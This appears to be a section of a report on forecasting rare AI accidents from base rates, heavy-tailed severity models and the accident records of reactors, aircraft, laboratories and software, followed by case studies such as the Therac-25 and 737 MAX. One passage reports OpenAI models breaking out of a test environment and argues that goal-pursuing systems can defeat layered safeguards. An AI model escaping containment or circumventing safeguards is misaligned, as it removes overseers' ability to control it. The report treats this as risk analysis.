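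Sevilla and Erdil solve the problem of units by dividing time into ever smaller intervals. The chance of no event in the next *t* years, after *T* years without one, then becomes 1/(1 + *t*/*T*), whatever the unit of time. However, this method still treats a year of light use as equal to a year of heavy use.

These choices matter a lot when estimating, for example, the probability that an AI accident will kill more than 50 people by the end of 2031. Language models have been in wide use for about four years with no confirmed civilian accident of that size, and about five years remain.

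| Method | Chance of at least one accident in five years |
|---|---|
| Laplace, with a prior based on railways and airlines | 23% |
| Jeffreys, one trial per year | 32% |
| Laplace, one trial per year | 50% |
| Sevilla and Erdil, calendar time | 56% |
| Sevilla and Erdil, amount of use, if the next five years bring ten times as much as the last four | 91% |

The range from 23 to 91 percent comes from a single observation, that nothing has happened yet.

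The lowest figure uses a correction from *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong post. Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance of the event on the first trial, which is usually far too high. In 2003, for example, it would have given the Gherkin, a newly finished office tower in London, a 50 percent chance of collapsing within a year. The post recommends choosing a sensible first-year chance from a reference class and changing the formula to match. Early railways and airlines operated for an average of 14 years before a mass-casualty accident, so the table uses a first-year chance of 1 in 14. After four years without such an event, the chance falls to 1 in 18.

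*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, applies the same kind of correction to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Its forecasts depend on four choices: the chance of success on the first trial, the weight given to that prior, when the trials began, and what counts as a trial. Stating these choices lets critics see which one to dispute, though it doesn't settle what they should be.

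### A few failures over a known amount of use

Once some failures have occurred, the usual model is the *Poisson distribution*. It assumes that failures happen independently at a constant rate. If the rate is λ per hour and the exposure is *T* hours, the expected number of failures is λ*T*, and the chance of exactly *k* failures is:

e^(−λ*T*) × (λ*T*)ᵏ / *k*!

If a system fails *k* times in *T* hours, the best simple estimate of its hourly failure rate is *k*/*T*. Two failures in 1,000 hours give a rate of 0.002 per hour. But chance strongly affects small counts. The usual 95 percent interval excludes any rate that would give less than a 2.5 percent chance of *k* or more failures, or less than a 2.5 percent chance of *k* or fewer.

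| Failures observed | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 30 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

Dividing these by the exposure gives rates, so two failures in 1,000 hours are consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 failures per 1,000 hours.

The railway and airline class also has two events, in 28 years of waiting. Its five-year estimate is about 31 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 63 percent. The calculation differs slightly from the one in the table because each record ends with an accident. The interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that railways and airlines are the wrong comparison.

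Bayesian forecasters combine the Poisson model with a prior for the rate. In July 2022, Sevilla and Erdil used the three most recent earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile to estimate the chance of another before 2030. Their method gave 62 percent, and a monthly version of Laplace's rule gave 76 percent. The choice of prior mattered less when they used 14 earthquakes since 1906. Their method then gave 56 percent, and a yearly version of Laplace's rule gave 60 percent. They left the first earthquake out of each count because a record that begins with an event always contains at least one, so that event is no evidence about the rate. For the same reason, the first famous AI accident is no evidence about the rate of accidents if the record starts with it.

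### Failures that come in clusters

The Poisson model does not fit when one failure makes others more likely, or when several have the same cause. This is a particular concern for AI because many copies of a model can share one flaw.

Suppose hospitals using the same AI agent report ten medication errors in a year. If the errors are independent, the 95 percent interval for the expected number is 4.8 to 18.4. If instead two faulty updates caused five errors each, there were only two independent events. Assuming every faulty update causes five errors, the interval widens to 1.2 to 36.

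Clusters also make quiet periods less reassuring. If ten independent errors were expected per year, the chance of a year with none would be about 1 in 22,000, so after such a year the managers could be confident that something had improved. If two faulty updates are expected per year, the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 7.

Terrorist attacks show how far real events can depart from a constant rate. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) reports that the number of deadly attacks worldwide rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006. Much of the increase came from the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan. If attacks had followed a Poisson distribution with a constant rate of 180 a year, the annual count would rarely have differed from that by more than about 27.

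### How severe a failure might be

Many kinds of disaster have a heavy tail, and the simplest way to describe one is a *power law*, also known as a Pareto distribution:

P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)ᵃ

Here *X* is the harm an event causes, *m* is the smallest harm counted, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly larger events become rarer. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail. If the class contains events with at least 10 deaths, the chance that a given event exceeds 10,000 deaths is (10/10,000)ᵃ, or 0.001ᵃ.

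| An event of at least 10 deaths exceeds | If *a* = 0.7 | If *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths | 20% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 deaths | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 deaths | 0.8% | 0.003% |

The two exponents give estimates that differ by a factor of six at 100 deaths and by a factor of 250 at 10,000. Most records contain many small events and very few large ones, so they provide the least information about large events, where the choice of exponent matters most.

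The exponent also determines whether the average number of deaths per event is finite. The average is infinite whenever *a* is 1 or less. If events are grouped into bands of 10 to 100 deaths, 100 to 1,000, and so on, events in each band kill ten times as many people as those in the band before but are 10ᵃ times rarer. If *a* is 1.5, they are about 32 times rarer, so each band adds about a third as much to the average as the previous one, and the average is 30 deaths. If *a* is 1, every band adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit. If *a* is 0.7, events become only about five times rarer, and each band adds twice as much as the last.

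Real losses are finite, since no accident can kill more people than exist. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept this but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that capping them can give unstable or misleading results. With *a* = 0.7 and a cap of one million deaths, events that kill at least 10 people kill about 1,000 on average. With a cap of eight billion, the average is about 15,600. Both averages are finite, but they depend mostly on the cap, which past events cannot help to set.

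When the exponent *a* is 1 or less, the average of the recorded losses never converges to a finite value, however long the record becomes. This problem arises in practice. Chen and Wang's review lists exponents of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and cyber losses.

Even when the true average is finite, a short record usually understates it. With 20 events and *a* = 1.5, there is a 50 percent chance that the largest event kills fewer than about 95 people, yet about a third of all expected deaths come from events that kill more than that number. For wars with more than 10,000 victims, Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates that the true average is three to four times the recorded average, and that 96 percent of these wars fall below the true average.

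Uncertainty about the exponent raises the expected harm further, as Taleb showed in *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws* (2016). If *a* is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the mean death toll per event is either 60 or 22.5. The expected toll is then about 41, whereas a forecaster who used only the middle value of 1.5 would expect 30.

### The worst event so far

People often treat the worst event on record as the worst that can happen. Taleb called this the *Lucretius problem*, after the Roman poet. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI, where the record is short and there may be possible harms that no one has thought of.

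The assumption is unsafe because the next event may be much worse than any before it. If *n* past events and the next one all come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the next event has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of setting a new record. Under a power law with tail exponent *a*, the chance that a new record is at least twice as bad as the old one is 2⁻ᵃ, which is 35 percent if *a* is 1.5 and 62 percent if *a* is 0.7.

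The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest terrorist attack in Clauset and Woodard's data, which covered 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Clauset and Woodard estimated how likely an attack of that size had been by fitting a curve to the other attacks. For attacks that killed at least 10 people, they found a power law equivalent to *a* = 1.4. The chance that one such attack kills at least 2,749 people, the reported toll in New York, is then about 1 in 2,600. There were roughly 1,000 such attacks, so the chance that at least one would be that large was about a third.

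Their full calculation gave 11 to 35 percent, depending on the curve. Two other heavy-tailed curves fitted the data about as well as the power law and gave the lower figures. They found a similar risk using only attacks from before September 11, so a forecaster in 2000 could have seen that an attack on this scale was plausible. The threefold range shows how imprecise the estimate would have been. The method relied on about a thousand severe attacks, and no comparable record exists for severe AI accidents.

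### Combining frequency and severity

Insurers combine the two estimates in a *compound Poisson model*. The number of events *N* in a period follows a Poisson distribution, each event causes a random loss *Z*, and the total harm is the sum:

*X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, with *n* = *N*

If the average loss is finite, the expected total is the expected number of events times the average loss. Suppose AI accidents with at least 10 deaths happen twice a year, so forecasters expect ten in five years. If the exponent *a* is 1.5, the expected toll is 10 × 30 = 300 deaths, and the chance that at least one accident kills more than 10,000 people is about 0.03 percent. If *a* is 0.7, that chance is about 8 percent and the expected toll is infinite. Doubling the number of accidents would roughly double either chance, so in this example an error in the exponent changes the forecast far more than an error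 in the frequency.

The basic model assumes that losses are independent of one another and of the number of events, and that analysts know what kinds of event to include. Carpenter and colleagues consider the last assumption the weakest for AI. They propose that one group write detailed accident scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. This would help with harms that nobody has yet considered, but the estimates would still be judgments. Their mathematical version also requires the average loss to be finite, which rules out the heaviest tails.

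### When the rate itself changes

All the formulas so far assume that the future resembles the past, so even a simple trend can make them misleading. If a system fails once in its first year, then two, four and eight times in the next three years, it averages 3.75 failures a year. If the trend continues, it will fail 16 times in the fifth year.

Clauset and Woodard show how strongly a forecast can depend on the expected number of events. For the decade from 2012 to 2021, they estimated the chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 under three assumptions:

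| Deadly attacks per year | Chance of at least one attack that large in the decade |
|---|---|
| 400 | 4 to 12% |
| 2,000 | 19 to 46% |
| 10,000 | 64 to 94% |

Forecasters of attacks could use past data to estimate how severe attacks might be, but they had to guess how many there would be. Someone forecasting AI accidents similarly has to guess how much use will grow. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that more use also exposes rarer failures, because a model that behaves well in a small test may still fail somewhere among billions of requests.

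The failure rate can also change when people use a system for something new. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the format of a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. If formatting can change a model's behavior this much, a failure rate measured on customer-service chats may be a poor guide to how often the same model would fail when running a power grid.

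A new use may also reveal a new kind of failure. Statisticians estimate the chance of this with a method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 1,000 test runs produce 12 kinds of failure that appear exactly once, the chance that the next run shows an unseen kind is about 12 in 1,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper bound that developers can check after every run. An ordinary bound would be unreliable because a developer who keeps checking and stops at the first good result will sometimes stop on one that was good by chance. The paper's method can also correct for known differences between test tasks and real use, but not for uses that nobody foresaw. The bound applies only to how often new kinds of failure appear and does not cover how much harm they do.

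Finally, developers replace their models often, and it is unclear how much of the old version's record applies to the new one. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes giving each piece of safety evidence an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so that a change cancels only the evidence it affects. For example, a company that changes the payment tool of its refund agent would have to repeat only the tests that involved payments. Srivastava has not yet tested whether this method improves decisions. The method is also harder to apply when the model itself changes, since almost every test depends on the model.

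Developers can also measure a new version's failure rate before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with the current model, having the candidate model write the next reply, and counting its failures. After release, the developer measures the same failures in real use and compares the two rates. This keeps the test close to what users ask, but it covers only one reply at a time, so it can miss failures that develop as users adapt to the new model.

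## Accident records of reactors, aircraft, laboratories and software

AI's record is too short to show how often it causes disasters, so forecasters use the records of older technologies. Nuclear reactors, airliners, microbiology laboratories and business software have all had serious accidents, and people have tried to estimate a rate for each. The records differ greatly in quality. Airlines count nearly every flight, while nobody knows how many hours people spend handling dangerous pathogens.

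### Reactors: the calculated rate and the record

Nuclear engineers once had the same problem as AI forecasters. *Your Book Review*, discussing a history of nuclear regulation, notes that commercial plants ran for about fifteen years without a major accident, which left the industry with no failure rate to measure. Engineers had to calculate one instead.

Early estimates of the chance of a reactor catastrophe were far too optimistic. In 1966 General Electric argued that a catastrophe required three safety systems to fail and that each would fail once in 100 years, so the chance was one in a million per year. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, explains why multiplying probabilities in this way is wrong. The Fukushima plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators, and in 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of them. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing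 in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 in the same year would be about 1 in 85 billion.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full calculation, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. It took 60 people three years. The team drew event trees, which start from an initial failure such as a burst pipe and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails, and fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Failure rates were known for many of these parts, and the team combined them into an estimate for the whole plant of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. American plants of this type had then run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a melt. By the rule of three, that record could show only that the rate was below about one melt per 67 reactor-years, so nearly all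 the evidence for the much lower estimate came from the model.

Raju compared such calculations with what happened. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years.

| What counts as an accident | Accidents | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Significant melting of fuel | 8 | 1 in 1,906 |
| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors counted once | 6 | 1 in 2,541 |
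| Large release of radioactivity | 5 | 1 in 3,049 |
| The same, with Fukushima counted once | 3 | 1 in 5,082 |

Even the last row is open to dispute, because it includes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which gave the public no significant dose of radiation, according to *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016), an NRC history of the study. Without that accident, the rate is about 1 in 7,600. Estimates vary just as widely with the level chosen on the official severity scale, which runs from 1 to 7. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) estimates a 14 percent chance of a level 7 accident in five randomly chosen years, and a 67 percent chance of one at level 4 or above.

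At the 1975 estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, 0.76 melts would be expected worldwide by the end of 2012, but there were eight. If the melts were independent, the chance of eight or more at that rate would be about 1 in 700,000. Counting Fukushima's three melts as one reduces the total to six, and the chance of six or more is about 1 in 7,000. However, the study gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. At the top of that range, one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, the chance of six or more would be 19 percent.

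The study also covered only American water-cooled reactors, whereas three of the eight melts, at Chernobyl and at Saint-Laurent in France, happened in graphite-moderated reactors. American plants had run for about 500 reactor-years when Three Mile Island melted, according to *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a forum post. About 100 American reactors have run for most of the time since without another melt. One melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years is consistent with any rate from 1 in 900 reactor-years to 1 in 200,000. The 1975 figure was therefore much too low as a forecast for the world, but the American record is too short to refute it for the plants the study covered.

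In 1978, a review led by the physicist Hal Lewis found that the study understated its uncertainties and dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error. The NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island. Yet the accident began with a small loss of coolant, a type of failure that the study had identified as more important than people had thought. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis review, said decades later that the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". The fault trees were apparently more useful for showing engineers which failures to examine than for giving the public an estimate of the risk.

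### What reactor accidents cost

Counting meltdowns gives Three Mile Island and Chernobyl equal weight. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, measured accidents by their cost in dollars. They collected 174 events from 1946 to 2014 that had killed someone or done at least $50,000 of damage, and valued each death at $6 million. The rate of events costing over $20 million fell from the 1970s, then leveled off after Chernobyl at 2 to 3 per 1,000 reactor-years. That is 10 to 15 times the rate of large releases in the last row of the table.

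The median cost of accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail of the cost distribution became heavier. The team estimated a power-law exponent of 0.55 for the later period, so an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times rarer. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 percent of the damage from all 174 events.

Because the tail is so heavy, the expected annual loss depends on the worst accident assumed possible. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, the expected loss is about $1.5 billion. If one could cost ten times as much, it is $5.5 billion. The team estimated an even chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, but warned of "tremendous" uncertainty. A revised estimate the following year put the period at 60 to 150 years.

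The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated accident costs less accurately than accident frequency. The largest accident it modeled would cost $14 billion, or about $60 billion in 2013 money, and had a one in a billion chance per reactor-year. Wheatley and colleagues put the cost of Fukushima at roughly $165 billion. Their total, unlike the study's, includes the lost plant and the deaths, but this can hardly explain why an accident with those odds happened within the first 15,000 reactor-years. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared calculated and recorded losses more systematically, using 99 events, and also found that the calculations largely underestimated the recorded losses.

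Specialists in these calculations reply that critics misread them, because many of the calculations cover only faults that begin inside the plant during normal operation and were never meant to estimate the total risk. Other experts object that every reactor is unique and that the industry fixes each fault it discovers, so the recorded accidents happened to plants that have since changed. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same difficulty with every customer who learns from experience, and still find stable patterns. Their reply is convincing for accidents of ordinary size but weaker for the largest ones, because the tail after 1980 is estimated from 59 events and only a handful of them determine its far end. NEI (2011), the American trade body, made a broader criticism, accusing Sovacool of ignoring the industry's strong safety record in an earlier article.

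Two of the three authors later reached a milder conclusion by counting near misses. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) took events that could have led to a meltdown, estimated the chance that each would have done so, added up the chances and divided by the reactor-years. The estimated American meltdown rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 and an average cost of $100 billion, accidents would add about a tenth of a cent to the price of a kilowatt-hour, several times less than the equivalent harm from fossil fuels. One author works at a nuclear plant, but a more important weakness is that the chance assigned to each near miss comes from the same kind of model that the method is supposed to check. The NRC's models had omitted 30 percent of the significant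 American near misses between 2000 and 2010.

Near misses give researchers far more data. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* holds 1,250 events. Sornette and Ayoub (2022) use a large database of this kind in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* and attribute 95 percent of the risk to causes outside the plant, like the tsunami that disabled the generators.

### Aircraft

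Aviation has the best record of the four. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that airlines worldwide had one passenger death per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 and one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a 39-fold drop in risk.

The accident rate still depends on how an accident is defined. The differing counts of fatal accidents for 2025 give rates from 0.08 to 0.31 per million flights, while IATA's rate for accidents of all kinds is 1.32. A crash rarely kills more people than the aircraft involved can carry, so the severity of aircraft accidents has a much shorter tail than that of reactor accidents.

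Aviation regulators derived their best-known safety target from a base rate. Early records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore decided that new designs should have no more than one system-caused accident per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each failure to occur once per billion flight hours. The number 100 was a round guess, so the target is only partly based on accident records.

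Certification has worked well for aviation software. Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under aviation's main standard. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are consistent with this, because the flight-control software did what its designers had specified and the specification was dangerous. This kind of certification checks a program against its requirements, so it offers less protection when nobody can write complete requirements, as with a general-purpose AI model.

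### Laboratories

A survey published in 1976 collected 3,921 infections from around the world that people caught while working with dangerous microbes. About 4 percent were fatal, and fewer than one in five could be traced to a known accident. Nobody knows how many infections went unreported or how much laboratory work was done over the same period.

Two American estimates of laboratory infection risk show how much the choice of exposure measure matters. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby noted four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years at high-containment laboratories, or 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. At one government institute they found three infections in 634,500 working hours, or about 1 percent per full-time worker per year. For a laboratory with ten full-time workers, the first record implies a 0.2 percent annual chance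 of an infection and the second about 9 percent. No worldwide count exists to show whether the rate is rising or falling.

Most infections stop with the worker, so counting only escapes into the community gives a far lower rate. The known escapes vary enormously in size:

- In 1978 smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a photographer who worked in the same building.
- In 1979 anthrax from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people.
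- In 2004 SARS from a Beijing laboratory infected nine people and killed one.
- In 2019 a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, released bacteria that infected more than 10,000 people, with no reported deaths.

The largest possible cases are in dispute. The influenza strain that spread worldwide in 1977 closely resembled strains from the early 1950s, and many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The origin of Covid-19, with more than seven million confirmed deaths, remains unsettled. If either pandemic came from a laboratory, it outweighs all other entries in the record combined. A forecaster using this class must first decide whether to include these pandemics, a judgment that cannot be settled by statistical methods.

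### Software and cyber losses

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its software. The update caused the program to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already failed. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and the risk-modeling firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion directly.

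A failure rate for events like the CrowdStrike outage is hard to define because it depends on whether one counts updates or machines. CrowdStrike had one disaster in a very long series of updates, but that one update crashed 8.5 million machines in a morning. Counting updates is better for estimating how often such disasters happen, and counting machines is better for estimating how bad they are.

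Counting expensive events per year avoids the problem of measuring exposure. At least four cyber events between 2017 and 2025 cost more than $1 billion each: the NotPetya malware in 2017, the attack on the payments company Change Healthcare in 2024, the CrowdStrike outage, and the attack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025. At that rate, the chance of at least one such event in a five-year period is about 89 percent. The chance falls to 67 percent if one counts only NotPetya and CrowdStrike, in which the same code directly disabled many organizations.

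Failures of ordinary software thus already exceed this report's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe about once every two years, usually without killing many people. If the overall rate stayed the same and AI systems caused a tenth of these failures, the chance of at least one AI catastrophe in five years would be about 20 percent. If they caused half, it would be 67 percent. An AI failure that costs $1 billion is therefore much easier to foresee from past cases than one that kills 50 people.

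The tail is about as heavy as that of reactor accidents. The exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 in Chen and Wang's review mean that a loss ten times as large is only four or five times rarer. The long-term trend is unclear, since companies report more incidents than they used to and nobody tracks the amount of use that produced them.

### How well each class fits AI

The rates above are useful for AI only if similar causes are at work.

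| Feature | Reactors | Aircraft | Laboratories | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies fail together | Sometimes, at one site | Sometimes, within one model | Rarely | Often |
| Hostile people cause many failures | No | No | No | Yes |
| The technology itself pursues goals | No | No | No | No |
| Usual time between versions | Decades | Years | Years | Hours to months |
| Outside safety regulation | Strict | Strict | Uneven | Light |

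AI resembles software more closely than it resembles reactors, aircraft or laboratories in three ways. Both run as many identical copies, face deliberate attacks and can fail quickly. All the copies of an AI model can fail at once, as the copies of CrowdStrike's program did. In the other industries, operators usually have time to react to the first failure. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people, and the grounding prevented a third crash.

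A failure rate measured in normal conditions is unreliable when users are hostile. Levy and Perl point out that aviation standards model failures as random events, not as the work of an adversary. A fault that occurs once in a billion random inputs may occur every time for an attacker who has found an input that triggers it. Data on cyber losses already include attacks, while figures for reactors and airliners mostly leave them out.

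None of these classes covers a technology that pursues its own goals. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 found a way around a barrier, whereas a reactor does not search for gaps in its containment. This difference undermines calculations like General Electric's. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts would all fail together once in a million, but a system that keeps looking for a way through may defeat all three with the same method. Human hackers behave most like this, which is another reason to prefer the cyber record for AI agents.

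AI differs most from aviation and nuclear power in how it is regulated. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or food supply chains. A reactor inspection also stays valid for much longer than an AI audit, whose findings they say can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

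### Who compares AI with nuclear technology

Nuclear technology is the most popular comparison in writing about AI policy, although software fits better in several ways. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on the comparison and found that they use it for different purposes.

Researchers who think a transformative technology is near tend to study the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first bomb test in 1945, when scientists knew what might be coming and argued over secrecy. Security strategists take ideas from the Cold War, such as deterrence through mutual vulnerability. Advocates of an international agency study the International Atomic Energy Agency, often to explain why copying it would fail, since inspectors can find uranium more easily than software. A newer group interested in domestic safety rules studies nuclear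 power plants alongside aviation, medicines and finance, and borrows practices such as incident reporting, compulsory insurance and requiring operators to show that risks stay below a set limit.

Hatz argues that these uses remain valid despite the many differences between the technologies, because a failed treaty can serve as a warning even if AI is nothing like a bomb. That argument is reasonable for policy ideas but not for accident rates, which apply to AI only where the causes of accidents are similar. Hatz also finds that recent work draws more on the later decades of nuclear regulation than on the 1940s, and suggests that AI may be changing too fast for researchers to settle on the right period for comparison.

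### Early years or mature years

The choice of period can matter as much as the choice of technology.

| Record | Earlier rate | Later rate | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per airline boarding | 1 in 350,000 (1968–1977) | 1 in 13.7 million (2018–2022) | 39 times |
| American core melts per reactor-year, estimated from near misses | 1 in 435 (1969–1979) | 1 in 10,000 or lower | At least 23 times |
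| Actual melts worldwide per reactor-year | 1 in 1,500 (to 1986) | 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 4,600 (1986–2012) | 1.5 to 3 times |

The last row combines Raju's list with a letter in Inference, which puts the world's operating experience by the time of Chernobyl at about 6,000 reactor-years. The row's range depends on whether Fukushima counts as three accidents or one. The large gap between the two reactor rows may exist because American plants improved more than the rest, or because the near-miss models leave out the rare external events that cause real melts. The airline row probably understates the full improvement, because airlines had been flying for half a century by 1968.

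The *Reactor Safety Study* warned in 1975 against multiplying its accident rate by the number of reactors expected in 2000, because cars and aircraft had become safer with experience. Reactors did become safer, but this took money and accidents. American plants changed their equipment and training after Three Mile Island, and the Swiss plant at Beznau spent half a billion dollars on protected safety systems. A forecaster who applies the accident rate of a mature technology to AI assumes that AI developers have already done equivalent work.

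Most dangerous uses of AI are still new, so the early years of other technologies are the better guide to how often accidents will happen. The age of a use should be measured by how much relevant use there has been, not by the years since ChatGPT. Chatbots have answered billions of questions, so there is a long record of their everyday errors, but there is almost no record of the same models running chemical plants.

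Near-miss estimates for the same technology in the same country can lead to very different forecasts. Suppose AI agents run 1,000 industrial plants for five years and fail seriously at the rates those estimates give for meltdowns in American reactors. The 1970s rate gives an expected 11 or 12 serious failures, so at least one is almost certain. The rate of 1 in 10,000 gives an expected 0.5, or a 39 percent chance of at least one.

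A technology's mature years are more informative about severity, because early accidents tend to be small, as the first airline crashes were. The costliest reactor accident came after about 14,000 reactor-years worldwide, at a site where several large reactors stood side by side. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage could do so much damage only because thousands of companies relied on the same software.

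## Investigations of organisational failures

Forecasters also read investigations of single disasters, because accident rates don't explain why accidents happen. These investigations can be extremely detailed. Staff spent 18 months on the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Investigators can find out what people in an organization knew before an accident and why they did not act on it. They learn much less about how often similar organizations have accidents, because nobody investigates the years without one.

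### What a study of failures leaves out

Suppose 10 of 100 software projects fail, and investigators find that managers ignored warnings in 9 of the 10. The investigators still can't tell whether ignoring warnings makes failure more likely, because nobody checked how often managers ignored warnings in the 90 successful projects.

| Successful projects that also ignored warnings | Failure rate when managers ignored warnings | Failure rate when they did not |
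|---|---|---|
| 81 of 90 | 9 in 90, or 10% | 1 in 10, or 10% |
| 45 of 90 | 9 in 54, or 17% | 1 in 46, or 2% |
| 9 of 90 | 9 in 18, or 50% | 1 in 82, or 1% |

If 81 of the successful projects also ignored warnings, then ignoring warnings does not predict failure. An investigation of only the ten failures would produce the same findings in all three cases.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, drew on 30 years of taking part in accident investigations and reading reports on accidents involving software. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) found that every organization had used a risk calculation to persuade decision-makers that the accident could not happen. That is a good reason to distrust such calculations, but many industries produce them routinely, so plenty of systems that never had an accident must have had risk calculations too.

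Hindsight makes the problem worse because investigators know which warning turned out to be right and can pick it out from the many that did not.

### Four disasters and their warning signs

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers are repeating the organizational mistakes behind several famous disasters. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) Software or management was central to each of the four disasters below.

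The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for cancer patients, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some died. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that physically stopped the beam if the machine was set up wrongly. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

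After the first overdose, a hospital physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have caused it, and AECL's engineers said no. After the second, AECL blamed a faulty switch. It could not reproduce the fault but claimed its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant and Canadian regulators asked for an independent check on the part that had apparently failed, but AECL did not install one. Two patients in Tyler, Texas, received fatal overdoses the following spring.

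The Therac-20 contained the same software error that led to the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, but its interlocks prevented any injuries. This comparison is better evidence about the cause than any amount of detail about the Therac-25 alone. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, not of the software itself. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers wrongly treat safety as a property of the model alone when they take its benchmark scores as proof that it will be safe in use.

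The flight-control software behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing had not told most pilots that this software existed. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds, but one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". In 2016 a Boeing employee authorized to act for the regulator raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of the software, but did not report them to the regulator. The day before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out how to switch the system off. The captain left that step out of the report, so the next crew did not know about it.

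The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on pressure to compete with Airbus and on a regulator that had delegated too much of its work to Boeing. Kroll and colleagues see similar incentives at AI companies, where they say safety reviewers cannot veto a release. Brundage and colleagues warn against AI companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-checking in other industries. However, regulators also delegate work on aircraft that never have such a crash, and the committee did not try to measure how much delegation raises the risk.

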